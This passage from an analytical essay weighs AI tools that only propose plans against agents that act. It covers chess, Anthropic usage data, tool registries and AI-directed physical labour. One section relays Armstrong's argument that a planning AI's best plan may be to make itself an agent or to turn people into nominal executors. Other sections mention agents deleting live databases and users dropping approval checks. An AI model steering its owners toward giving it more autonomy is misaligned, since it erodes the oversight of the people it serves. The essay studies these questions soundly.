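A company would normally give such a plan to a trained technician, who would carry out more of it successfully than a novice. The trial therefore provides little evidence about how well skilled people execute such plans. It does suggest that replacing skilled staff with lower-paid people who follow an AI's instructions may save less than the difference in wages.

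### Advanced chess

Chess has a longer history of people working with programs that kept improving. In 1998 the champion Garry Kasparov introduced advanced chess, in which each player consults a chess program before moving. The program displays its analysis, and the person chooses and plays the move, much as in an artifact-only arrangement.

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* describes how the human share of the work shrank. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. By the early 2000s, players below grandmaster level left most of the play to the programs but still added a good deal of strength by choosing between moves that several programs suggested. From around 2007, Branwen writes, victories came increasingly from human mistakes that the opposing program could exploit, including clicks on the wrong part of the screen. A misclick is purely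 an error of execution, since the player has already picked the right move.

In 2017 Kasparov still maintained that a good operator with a computer could beat the best chess programs. In a tournament that year open to both programs and human–computer teams, a program playing by itself came first and the best team came third.

Software has since taken over even the choice between chess programs. According to *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, programs became so strong that for years there was no point in having a person choose between them. Later programs worked on quite different principles, which made the choice matter again. Researchers then built a system that combined up to ten programs and switched to another when one got stuck. It played better than DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero did alone.

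*Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) compares the same players in ordinary chess, in advanced chess, and in tournaments where programs play alone but people select and tune them. Players' ordinary chess skill stopped helping once programs entered the competition, but skill at working with the programs still gave some people a lasting advantage. That skill was unrelated, or even negatively related, to ordinary chess skill. This qualifies Branwen's account, but it gives little reason to think executors will remain useful. In the tournaments where programs played alone, people earned their advantage before the game began, and the software made every move.

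It is doubtful how far this generalises. *Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018), a LessWrong post, concludes from Branwen's remarks that no useful combination of human and machine will last more than ten years. A reader replied that one cannot easily extend a result from games with limited options and full information to everything people do. Branwen answered that enthusiasts for human–computer teams should not have generalised from chess either. That is a fair criticism of the enthusiasts, but the reader's objection still stands. A chess program has full information about the board, so the person who moves the pieces has no facts to add. The people who carry out the plans of the retailer's AI may have some, because the AI has only the information somebody has entered into a computer.

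### What executors add

People who carry out an AI's plan can discover problems that are not in the data the AI planned from. A warehouse worker loading boxes may find that a leak has soaked them, and a buyer who calls the manufacturer may learn that it is about to close for two weeks. A reviewer who approves the plan on a screen will not see either problem there.

People also repair plans without being asked. In the study by Wang and colleagues, two of the three freelancers who designed a company's web page made it work on phones and tablets as well as laptops, while all the agents' pages worked only on laptops. The instructions had not mentioned phones, but the freelancers presumably knew that clients expect this. A plan for people can leave out many such details, which saves some explaining.

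The break-even rule can be used to estimate what this help is worth. Suppose 5% of the AI's plans contain a serious fault, the executor notices 40% of the faults, and each fault costs $1,000 if missed. The executor then prevents an average loss of $20 a plan, slightly less than the $22.40 that the agent would save. At $1,200 a fault, the executor prevents $24 and is worth keeping. These sums leave out the executor's own errors, such as typing 5,000 kettles instead of 500, and any repairs the agent could make itself.

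Branwen suspects that people's errors eventually outweigh the mistakes they fix. He points out that human error now causes the overwhelming majority of airline accidents, and he finds it unclear whether a human pilot makes a flight safer on balance. But accident records cannot settle this, because they leave out the flights on which a pilot corrected the autopilot and landed normally. His stronger argument is that people who mostly follow a machine's instructions lose the skill they would need to correct it, as happens to drivers who rely on satellite navigation.

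Human executors also become less valuable as the plans improve. If only 1% of plans contain a fault and each fault costs $1,000, a person who catches the same share of faults as before prevents an average loss of $4 per plan. At that fault rate, the retailer would save money by letting the agent carry out the plans itself, unless the average fault cost more than $5,600.

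## Does an AI that never acts fall behind in ability?

People who carry out an AI's plans become less useful as the plans contain fewer faults, so it matters how an AI gets better at planning. Branwen's economic argument, that agents save time and money, takes the AI's ability as given. The second half of *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that an AI trained to act will also reason and predict better than one that only answers questions. To learn well, a system has to choose what to look at, what to test and how long to think, and Branwen counts each of these choices as an action. If he is right, a company that keeps its AI away from the ordering system will get worse plans as well as slower ones.

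### An agent can always choose only to answer

Branwen offers what he calls a trivial proof. An agent can do everything a tool can, because it can limit itself to communicating. Where acting doesn't help, it performs as well as the tool, and where acting does help, it performs better. If T is the set of answers open to a tool, A is the set of further actions open to an agent, and V(x) is the value of choosing x, then

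max V(x) over T ∪ A ≥ max V(x) over T

Extra options cannot make the best option worse.

But a trained system has to find out which option is best. Branwen himself says the agent needs enough data to learn to stop acting where actions don't help, and must look far enough ahead to benefit from exploration. The amount of data it needs depends on how much results vary. Suppose that reporting a stock problem to the buyer is worth $10 on average to the kettle retailer and changing the order directly is worth $9, but individual results vary with a standard deviation of $10. If an agent tries each option 25 times and keeps the one with the higher average, it will wrongly settle on changing orders 36% of the time. After 2,500 tries of each, the risk falls to about 1 in 5,000. A tool cannot make this mistake, because it can only report.

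The proof also leaves out the training budget. An agent uses part of its data and computing power to learn when and how to act. Branwen concedes that training may take much more computing power and that the agent may need either more or less data overall. He still expects the agent to end up better, and thinks its lead will probably grow as computers and datasets do. He may be right, but the proof doesn't show which system a developer with a fixed budget should build.

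### Choosing what to test

Experiments provide better support for Branwen. Suppose the retailer wants to know how far a kettle must fall for its handle to crack. The answer lies between 0 and 1,024 millimetres, all the kettles are identical, and each drop gives a clear result. In a fixed experiment, the retailer chooses every height in advance. To be sure of finding the breaking point to within a millimetre, it must test every whole millimetre from 1 to 1,023, which takes 1,023 kettles. An adaptive experiment starts at 512 millimetres. If the handle cracks, the next drop is from 256, and if it survives, the next is from 768. Each drop halves the remaining range, so ten kettles are enough.

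More generally, a fixed experiment needs about 1/ε tests to find the breaking point with an error of ε (as a share of the range), while an adaptive one needs about log₂(1/ε). Branwen takes a result of this form from Burr Settles's 2010 survey of active learning, in which a program chooses which examples it gets answers for.

The advantage shrinks when results are noisy. If the retailer tests prices, chance also affects sales, so the retailer needs many customers at each price before it can rule one out. Branwen mentions possible gains of 50% or more over an even split for experiments that divide their subjects among several options, which is useful but far less than a hundredfold.

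The AI can name a height, wait for a technician to drop a kettle and report whether the handle cracked, and then name the next height. If each handoff and drop takes an hour, the ten drops take ten hours. An agent with a robot arm that needs five minutes a drop would finish in 50 minutes, but it would break no fewer kettles. The experiment's main advantage is that the AI sees each result before it chooses the next height. People can carry out every drop without losing that advantage, unless they ask the AI to write down every height in one plan.

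Much of Branwen's other evidence concerns choices inside the computer. He describes neural networks that decide which part of an image to examine, how long to work on a hard question and which training examples to study next, and others that design new networks. These choices improve performance, but an AI can make all of them without a bank account or a robot arm. The only difference between Branwen's agent and a well-built AI in an artifact-only arrangement is that the agent can also learn by trial and error in an outside environment.

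### What an AI learns when people carry out its plans

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), leading reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton argue that this outside experience will soon matter most. They think AI developers have used up, or soon will, most of the human-written data that could improve a strong system. They also criticise "prejudgement", in which an expert scores an AI's advice before anyone has tried it. An AI trained this way cannot discover a strategy that the expert underrates. They prefer "grounded" rewards, which come from results, such as a student's exam marks or a company's sales.

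Silver and Sutton's reasoning conflicts with the safety argument for scoring an AI on its artifacts rather than on later sales. By their reasoning, a retailer that scores its AI in this safer way also limits how good the AI's plans can become.

Yet people can carry out an AI's plans without prejudging them. In one of Silver and Sutton's own examples, a user reports whether a cake was tasty, and the AI learns to give better recipes. The AI only writes the recipe and a person does the baking, but the reward still depends on how the cake tastes.

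Having people carry out the plans can weaken the learning signal in other ways. Results arrive later and less often, because each cycle takes longer. Staff may not record what happened. They may also change the plan, leading the AI to attribute the effects of their changes to its own advice.

Suppose a price cut sells ten more kettles a week. The AI recommends a cut in half the weeks, but in 30% of all weeks the staff do the opposite without telling it. Sales rise by an average of seven kettles in the weeks when it recommended a cut and three in the weeks when it didn't. The AI therefore measures an effect of four kettles instead of ten. The data needed to detect an effect grows with the inverse square of its size, so the AI needs about six times as many weeks (10/4 squared). If the staff also record only one week in five, it needs about 31 times as many. More data will not help if the staff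 cut prices only when they expect a busy week, because cuts will then look more effective than they are.

The retailer can easily remove most of the dilution by having the AI learn from the price each customer paid, which the website already records, instead of the price the AI recommended. A short note from the staff about why they ignored the plan would help with the rest, but the delay is harder to remove.

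To learn from the results, the AI also has to receive them. Silver and Sutton observed in 2025 that language models typically carried over little or nothing from one exchange to the next. If a model's developer never trains it on the retailer's results, the model will gain no lasting skill from them, whoever carried out the plan.

### Where the ability of current models comes from

In *GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak (2023) doubts that intelligence and agency have to grow together. He compares intelligence to strength. He is much weaker than Olga Liashchuk, who can carry 300 kilograms for 24 metres, but with a forklift he would be stronger than her. He argues that GPT models can work as forklifts for the mind. Developers used the vast majority of the models' training compute to teach them to predict how text continues. This made them general problem-solvers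 without making them agents, though a developer can turn one into an agent with some further training or just a prompt.

On this view, tools and agents specialise. A large model trained on static data does most of the intellectual work, and a thin layer on top adapts it for conversation or action. Prediction also suits large-scale training because the text already contains the answer. If each adjustment to a model required an hour's wait for a real result, a million successive adjustments would take about 114 years.

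Barak's argument makes human executors look like less of a disadvantage, since the AI they work with need not be less intelligent. But it also implies that they are easier to replace, because Barak notes that the driver of the forklift may be a person or another AI. A company that has the model therefore already has most of what it needs for an agent.

Branwen answers that data from human experts has large gaps. Experts avoid the stupidest mistakes, so a system that only imitates them never learns what follows from such mistakes and may fail badly outside routine use. He points to AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. It reached professional level by learning to predict human players' moves, then became superhuman by playing against itself.

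Mathematics is a newer case. According to Silver and Sutton, AlphaProof started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs that mathematicians had written over many years. It then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a program that checks proofs, and became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. They also quote the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, which reported that a model developed advanced problem-solving strategies by itself when given the right incentives. They add that coding models have increasingly learned from running code and observing the results.

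Developers of leading models therefore use both methods. LawZero, a Montreal non-profit on the opposite side of the debate, wants to replace this kind of training, but its *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) similarly describes today's most powerful systems as learning first by imitating human text and then from rewards for answers that users approve of. Barak seems right about where these systems' general ability begins, and Branwen about how developers increase it. However, Barak's remark about computing dates from May 2023, and neither Silver and Sutton nor LawZero reports how developers now divide computing between the two stages.

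The dispute depends partly on what counts as a tool. Branwen's tool AI is trained without reinforcement learning and has no means to affect the outside world. An artifact-only arrangement imposes only the second restriction. AlphaProof learned by acting, but only inside a proof checker, and it produces proofs for people to read. A coding model can likewise run millions of programs in a sealed test environment during training and later write a script for one of the retailer's employees to run. It keeps the skill it gained from acting even though it no longer acts. Branwen is probably right that an AI trained only on static data falls behind, but it doesn't follow that having people carry out an AI's plans makes it fall behind.

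Training in simulation works best, though, where a computer can tell whether an attempt succeeded, as with a proof or a game of Go. Silver and Sutton write that earlier agents mastered poker and the video game StarCraft II in simulators but did not extend that success to open-ended problems in the real world. No simulator can reliably predict how a manufacturer will respond to a low offer from the retailer, so the retailer's AI needs real results to learn this. With human executors, those results arrive more slowly and are less complete. Simulated practice also rewards the AI for pursuing goals, so the AI may develop the unwanted aims that Karnofsky hoped a tool would not have.

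### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who founded LawZero in 2025, wants to build a highly capable AI without training it to pursue goals, even in simulation. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) call it Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. One part would generate theories that explain the available data, and another would use them to answer questions and attach a probability to each answer. The researchers claim that people could use these probabilities to design experiments, so scientific discovery would not need agents trained by reinforcement learning. In the kettle test, for example, if a system considers every breaking point equally likely, its probabilities already imply that 512 millimetres is the most informative first drop.

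Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, develop the idea mathematically. Their predictor Q estimates the probability that a statement y is true in context x:

Q(y | x) ≈ Pₙ(y | x)

Here Pₙ is the Bayesian posterior, which is what an ideal reasoner would believe after updating some initial probabilities on a dataset of n examples. The dataset separates claims from facts. If a manufacturer promises delivery in six weeks, the predictor learns that the manufacturer said so and treats the actual delivery date as a separate question.

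Training never rewards the predictor for what happens after someone uses its answers. If the retailer follows a forecast and sales fall, the developers can add that result to the dataset for a later version, but they are not allowed to use it to adjust or select the current one. Scientist AI can therefore still learn from the world, but its developers deliberately give up rapid trial and error.

The main theorem in Bengio and colleagues limits the risk that training produces a dangerous predictor anyway:

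probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

The researchers group possible predictors by how well they meet the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. For illustration, if R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the risk would be at most one in a million. The researchers argue that R and C should be small, but they have not measured them.

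The theorem does not prove that the predictor would be as able as its rivals. The researchers' accuracy results assume that data and computing can grow without limit, and competitive performance depends on further assumptions. The researchers also describe what the step that separates claims from facts must achieve, but they do not give a finished method for it. LawZero's research page includes an experimental paper, but it tests whether existing open models can detect disturbances in their own internal activity. The claim that such a system could keep up therefore rests on theory for now. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a promotional book excerpt from November 2026.

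A successful Scientist AI might not keep people carrying out the plans either. In the design, separate code takes any actions the system needs, after the predictor estimates the harm. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a software agent that proposes to install a patch. Be Giant reports that the first job of Scientist AI will be to watch other companies' agents and block actions that seem too risky. It would then review the steps, and the agents would carry them out.

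### When the best plan uses the planner

An AI that only proposes plans is itself one of its owner's resources, so the best plan it can find may be for the owner to turn it into an agent. Stuart Armstrong concludes in *Tools want to become agents* that this is true for almost any goal, and that the plan becomes more attractive as the AI becomes more capable. The AI could recommend this plan without wanting anything, just by scoring plans correctly.

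The plan may also be less obvious. Armstrong suggests that it could involve copying the AI's software into an agent, or arranging for people to consult the AI often and always follow its advice. In the second case, people would still carry out every step, but only as nominal executors.

A commenter objected that a tool told to make a certain number of paperclips and then stop would not turn itself into an agent that makes paperclips forever. Armstrong replied that an AI that suggests a plan and then stops may still have suggested one that makes it an agent. The instruction limits only how long the AI works on the plan, not what the plan contains. He acknowledged that although his argument clearly holds in a toy case, the real question is how far it extends to realistic ones.

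The argument seems strongest in ordinary business, where the advice may be plainly correct. If the retailer asks how to respond faster to a rival's prices, an honest answer is to give the AI access to the shop's database, because nearly all of the delay comes from staff carrying out the plan. The retailer can refuse, or ask for the best plan that leaves every step to its staff, but the AI can then also calculate how much money that condition costs.

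## How far have AI agents taken over execution in computer work?

Many users have already connected AI systems to databases, mailboxes and payment services. They do this through tools, which here means functions in ordinary software that a model can call, and is unrelated to Karnofsky's "tool AI". Developers publish many of these tools online, where researchers can count them.

Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, collected 177,436 tools, in 19,388 packages called servers, that developers published between November 2024 and February 2026. All of the tools follow the Model Context Protocol, the most common standard for connecting models to outside software. Stein used a language model to sort the tools by function. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the model. Fourteen people who labelled samples by hand agreed with 81%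 of the model's choices.

| Class | Example | Share of published tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Search the internet | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Reasoning | Work through a biomedical question | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Action | Edit a file, send an email, steer a drone | 36.0% | 64.8% |

Tools for acting rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, although developers published more tools for reading. Among tools from registered companies, the share of downloads for acting tools rose from 21% to 71%.

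Most of the increase came from general tools that let an agent control a web browser or a whole computer. With such a tool, the kettle retailer's agent could order from a manufacturer that has never built a connection for AI by clicking through the order page that human buyers use. Peterffy's typing machine did much the same at Nasdaq in 1987.

These percentages are rough. Stein could find download figures for only 3,854 of the servers, and a download does not show that an agent called the tool. The method also counts each installation of a server as one use of every tool on it. If a server has three tools that read and six that act, one installation adds six action uses, even if the agent only reads. Stein warns that the data may mostly reflect what developers are trying out, and the data also leaves out companies' private tools.

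Stein's "action" also includes editing a file and running code in a sealed test environment, which may have no effect on the world beyond a better file or program. Software development and other IT work account for 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads. (On Smithery, a registry that records uses, the share was about 80%.) So part of the rise to 65% must come from agents that write and test programs, but Stein's figures do not show how much.

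The number of servers that can make payments grew about 34-fold, from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. This was roughly in line with the total number of public tools, which grew about 36-fold over the same period. But Stein finds unusually many action tools for high-stakes financial jobs. In other high-stakes jobs, the tools mostly handle less consequential tasks. Medical tools, for example, process images but do not authorise prescriptions.

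### From suggested code to released code

Agents have gone furthest in software development, where it is also easy to confuse producing code with putting it to use. Suppose the retailer's programmer wants the website to show a delivery date for each kettle. A few years ago she might have asked a chatbot for the code, pasted it into the right file, run it, and pasted any error message back into the chat. A coding agent opens the files itself, writes the change, runs the tests, reads the errors and tries again. If she has given it the right passwords, it can also put the new version on the live website.

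Customers see no change until that last step. Releasing the new code is an act, but the code itself is an artifact, even if the agent wrote every line and ran it a hundred times on a test copy of the site. Running a test can also be an act, if the agent tests the checkout page on the live shop and orders a real kettle.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged (added to the shared version of a program) in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The figure does not show who released the finished program, and it does not mean that Claude did 80% of the engineers' work. When Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers in August 2025, they said they could fully delegate up to 20% of their tasks, according to Shibu (2025), in *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI*.

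Records from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, come closer to showing who carries out the work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to classify who made each decision in about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counted as finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. Claude took about ten actions for each instruction from a person.

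This is nearly the reverse of the artifact-only arrangement, since the person mostly decides what to do and the AI does it.

The agents' work also shifted toward operating software during those seven months. This category, which includes deploying, configuring and monitoring software, rose from 14% to 21% of sessions, while fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. Because the category combines deploying with monitoring, the number of releases is unknown. The study also excludes sessions that run without a person taking part, which Anthropic says make up a substantial share of activity.

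Some programmers still do the last step themselves. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that in 7% of the cases where people interrupted Claude Code, they wanted to take the next step themselves, such as testing or deploying the code. When Claude stopped on its own, 12% of the time it was to ask for a password or other access it lacked. A company can therefore let an agent do nearly all the programming but withhold the password to its live website, so that a person has to release the result.

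By default, Claude Code asks its user to approve every action, so from the first day the user reviews the work instead of carrying it out. Anthropic found that people give up much of this reviewing as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals about 20% of the time, compared with over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, which suggests that many were still watching. Most turns are short, with a median of about 45 seconds, but the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeded rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

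### Execution outside software

For the same study, Anthropic examined 998,481 tool calls made through its API, the interface that lets customers build Claude into their own software. Nearly half were for software engineering, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent. About 73% of the calls appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

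The 0.8% figure is the share of calls that were irreversible, so it doesn't show how many jobs included an irreversible call. If an agent made 124 harmless calls on each job to look up stock, compare prices and fill in a form, and then sent a payment, only 0.8% of its calls would be irreversible, but every job would include one. The labels also come from Claude, and Anthropic could not tell whether the financial trades in the sample were real or tests.

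In everyday use, AI still often produces something for a person to use. According to Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), 93% of conversations in its chat app and in Cowork, its agent for general office work, produced a document, an explanation, a piece of code or some other output. The report also shows people taking less part in making these outputs. A blog post typically took 13 rounds of conversation in chat or Cowork but a single instruction in Claude Code, though a person may still have to publish it.

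Earlier editions of the index do not show a steady move towards handing over whole tasks. In September 2025, Anthropic classed 77% of business use through the API as automation, compared with about half of use in the chat app. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) then found that the share of collaborative use had risen slightly in both. PPC Land reports that it rose from 52% to 53% in the chat app, and attributes a sharp fall in API automation to a change in how Anthropic classified the work. "Automation" in these reports means that the user delegates a task with little discussion. Translating a contract would count, even though the contract has no effect until someone signs it.

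Anthropic probably shows how far a company can currently go in handing computer work to AI agents. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, AI agents working with employees logged six hours for every hour an employee worked. AI assistants there increasingly handle scheduling, email and purchase request reviews, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*. People still handle sales calls and interviews, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic says its workforce has been getting older*.

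Output per employee rose fastest in programming. Financial Express reports that engineers saved 5.1 times as many code changes in May 2026 as in December 2025. Over the same period, deals per salesperson grew only by a factor of 1.7 and invoices per accounts-payable employee by a factor of 1.4. An agent can produce more code whenever someone asks, but a deal needs a customer who agrees to buy. All these figures come from a company that sells the agents and was preparing to go public.

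Even at Anthropic, Claude spends about 80% of the time in interactive sessions waiting for human input, TechRadar reports. By Amdahl's law, removing all of that waiting would make a session at most five times faster. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention*, instead reports the finding as 80% of *delays* coming from waiting for people, which doesn't imply that limit. In either case, the people causing the delay are mostly deciding what to ask for next, answering questions or reading what the agent has done, rather than executing the work themselves. Wilmers and colleagues calculate that reading everything their agents write would take even non-technical employees half the working week.

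### What companies have gained

Large companies are adopting agents faster than they are profiting from AI. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect of AI on their earnings stayed at 37%. Anthropic's *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report* found that 86% of organisations use coding agents for production code, meaning code for real use. But Anthropic sells coding agents, and the 86% can include organisations whose own staff still release every program.

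Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose work MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. One possible explanation is Amdahl's law, which says that speeding up one step of a process can save no more than the time that step took. If coding became 2.8 times as fast and releases 1.3 times as frequent, coding would have taken about 36% of the time needed for each release before AI. Even instant coding would then raise releases by only 56%. This calculation is crude because 180% is the highest estimate and more coding activity is not quite the same as faster coding.

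Letting agents release the code as well would probably save companies little time, because a programmer can press the release button quickly. Interviews with companies suggest that the delay lies mainly in checking the code and deciding what to do with it. For Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), economists interviewed people at 58 companies that use Claude and examined nearly 300 uses of AI. According to Inc. Russia, 55% of the uses increased the amount or quality of work, while 19% had no tangible effect so far. In some of the cases with no effect, other stages of the work held back the result, and in others checking used up the time saved. In the interviews, the volume of AI output that people have to check came up 49 times, and limits set by regulators only four times.

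Some agents in the interviews carry out steps that used to need a person. Under30CEO's *AI Adoption Is Driving Output, Not Layoffs, Anthropic Study Finds* reports that 80 of the 100 internal tools interviewees had built with AI automated tasks people once did by hand. Other agents do things nobody did before, such as answering one dental office's late-night calls, which used to go to voicemail.

Companies rarely dismissed the people whose tasks they automated, but they did reduce hiring, according to Anthropic's summary. Press accounts differ on how common this was. Under30CEO writes that about two thirds of the firms hired fewer people than they otherwise would have, while TechRadar's *The underlying approach was to shift people's jobs* puts the share at around 11%. Nine firms also cut contracted work, such as outsourced programming and customer support. A company can therefore remove the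 people who carry out its work without dismissing any employees, by leaving posts empty and letting contracts run out.

### Do companies put people back?

Agents that carry out steps sometimes cause damage. Stein cites cases where agents deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records. It is harder to find out whether the companies involved then gave the work back to people.

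*Working with AI* includes one organisation that withdrew an agent after deploying it. According to Inc. Russia, the organisation did so because employees resisted the agent, not because the agent had failed. At another company, managers hoped AI would let them avoid 90% of their planned hiring of claims processors. Employees kept spending more than ten minutes checking some claims when two would have been enough, which used up part of the saving. Inc. Russia attributes this to fear of dismissal, though some of those employees may have been right to distrust the agent.

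The interviews are a poor guide to how often agents fail badly enough for a company to give them up. TechRadar points out that Anthropic interviewed only companies that were still using Claude, so any that tried it and quit are missing.

### Are rivals driving the change?

There is little evidence that companies let agents act because their rivals do. Adoption has been quick in places. InfoCom's *Η Anthropic περνά μπροστά από την OpenAI στις δαπάνες επιχειρήσεων για AI* (2026) reports that the share of Uber's engineers using AI coding tools rose from 32% to 84% within a few months, and that the company spent its whole 2026 AI budget in four months. That spending could reflect managers' fear of falling behind a competitor, but it could also mean that the engineers liked the tools.

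Some of the evidence suggests that people hand execution to agents for convenience rather than because of competition. Users approve actions automatically more often the longer they have used Claude Code, yet a programmer faces no more competition in her 750th session than in her first. She has probably grown tired of approving harmless steps, or learned which ones she can trust. Anthropic also concludes that models can handle more autonomy than users give them. If competition were forcing companies to hand over every step an agent could manage, that gap should be small.

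To separate the two causes, a researcher would have to compare companies whose close competitors had adopted agents with similar companies whose competitors had not. None of the studies of agent use described here does this. Electronic trading is still better evidence for competitive pressure, because customers could switch to a faster exchange immediately. A software company that keeps a person at the release step has much less to lose. If its rivals write far more code but release only 30% more often, and their downloads barely increase, its customers have little reason to leave.

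## Why do people still carry out AI plans in the physical world?

An agent can release a program or send a payment, but somebody still has to load the kettle retailer's boxes onto a lorry. Cheaper planning can even make a firm want more people for such work. Suppose moving a batch of stock to another warehouse would bring the retailer $120. Loading and driving would cost $60, and before AI, planning the move would have taken $100 of an analyst's time, so the retailer left the stock where it was. If AI cuts the planning cost to $1, the move makes a $59 profit. The AI will probably find many more moves like it, and each one needs a loader and a driver.

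The extra demand for people lasts only while they do the work more cheaply than a machine. A robot that loaded and drove for $30 would take over both the new moves and the old ones.

### AI-directed human labour

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a paper by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar for Forethought, which studies the effects of advanced AI, forecasts a stage of economic growth in which AI does the planning and people do the physical work. They expect AI to take over office work first, because office tasks produce far more training data and involve fewer real-world complications. Many office workers would then move into manual jobs.

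During the stage of AI-directed human labour, workers might wear phones that let an AI watch, listen and advise each of them in real time. The AI would also use the recordings to reorganise factories and coordinate large groups of people on complicated projects. None of this requires better robots. Once people are working about as efficiently as they can, further demand for labour would fund robots to replace them. Davidson still described AI-directed human labour as the first stage in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a later Forethought podcast conversation with his colleague Will MacAskill.

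The 2025 paper estimates that the stage could raise physical output about tenfold:

| Source of the gain | Factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | About 2 | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average |
| Better-run firms | About 3 | Top firms are about 3 times as productive as the average |
| More manual workers | About 2 | Office workers switch to manual jobs |
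| All three | About 10 | The product is 12, rounded down |

Davidson and Hadshar call the paper a rough research note, and all three factors look high. They also cite American labourers' wages, which run from $13 to $26 an hour, but the top of that range is only 1.3 times the middle. The comparison of workers within a firm is better evidence. The factor of 3 for firms probably double-counts some of the gain, since a firm may be unusually productive because it employs better workers. Such a firm may also own better machines, which an AI's advice cannot supply.

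Twice as many manual workers would not produce twice as much either, unless they also had twice as many machines and buildings. Economists often assume that 1% more labour alone raises output by about 0.6%. Doubling the workers would then multiply output by 2^0.6, or about 1.5. Multiplying this by 1.5 for better workers and 2 for better firms gives a total of about 4.5 times the original output.

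The estimate could also be too low. A comment on the LessWrong copy of *The Industrial Explosion* relays David Manheim's objection that the best workers may be many times better than average. In that case, an AI that brought everyone up to the best workers' standard would achieve much more than a doubling.

Even a gain of 4.5 would give employers a strong reason to keep people in physical jobs. The former office workers might also prolong the stage. They would compete for manual jobs and hold wages down, so employers would save less by replacing people with robots.

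### How soon would a robot pay for itself?

Forethought also estimates how quickly a humanoid robot would pay for itself if it could do every physical task as well as a person. An American manual labourer earns about $40,000 a year. The robot would work day and night, which triples the hours, and would be twice as productive per hour as the average worker, so its work would be worth $240,000 a year. Humanoid robots cost between $30,000 and $150,000 in 2025. At $100,000, the robot would pay for itself in five months.

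This result depends heavily on how well the robot works. If it works day and night but only half as fast as an average person, it does $60,000 worth of work a year and pays for itself in 20 months. If every two of these robots also need one person to watch them, the three shifts of watchers cost $120,000 a year, or $60,000 for each robot, so the robot never pays for itself.

Some robots still need people to operate them. In November 2026, Xataka's *Una startup paga 20 dólares la hora por pasear perros robot* described a San Francisco company, Dimensional, that was paying people $20 an hour to walk robot dogs around the city. Dimensional wants AI agents to control robots that carry boxes and shopping, but its founder, Stash Pomichter, said that agents were still very bad at controlling hardware. For now, a person steers each dog with a controller or an app, and carries the 15-kilogram machine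 back to the office if it overheats and shuts down. The price of the robots is not the obstacle for Dimensional, since each dog costs about $2,000, the same as 100 hours of a walker's pay.

The walks also help to train the walkers' replacements. Dimensional records how a competent person handles streets and crowds, then compares this with an agent's attempts to control the same robot. Other companies buy recordings of ordinary work. According to iProfesional's *La carrera global para alimentar la inteligencia artificial de los robots*, one platform, Shift, pays more than 35,000 people up to $30 an hour to record their daily tasks. Another, Human Archive, pays $1 to $10 an hour for recordings of plumbing, hotel and electrical work in developing countries. The phones that Davidson and Hadshar imagine on every worker would produce the same kind of data. The more closely an AI follows people's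 movements, the more examples it has for training a robot, so AI-directed human labour could be replaced sooner.

Contractors in Mexico and the Philippines also operate robots in American warehouses remotely, and these sessions produce training data too. The robots change where the worker is and probably what the employer pays, but a person still performs every step.

Machines took over physical work earlier where a firm could design the whole workplace around them. IMD's *Beyond chatbots* (2025) describes a plant near Mount Fuji where robots made by the Japanese company FANUC have assembled other FANUC robots around the clock since 2001, without lights or human supervision. The plant is much easier to automate than a street or a shop because the parts are the same every day and there are no customers.

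Even perfect robots would take years to replace most of the people who carry out AI plans, because factories would first have to build them. Forethought estimates that fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots have ever been made, so reaching 100 million would take ten doublings. The world's stock of robots of all kinds took six years to double most recently, but Forethought tentatively estimates that with AI in control a doubling might take about a year. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, similarly concludes from American industrial data that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. At that rate, the ten doublings would take ten years. If the growth rate also doubled after every three doublings, which is within Forethought's range, they would take about five and a half years.

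### Agents that hire people

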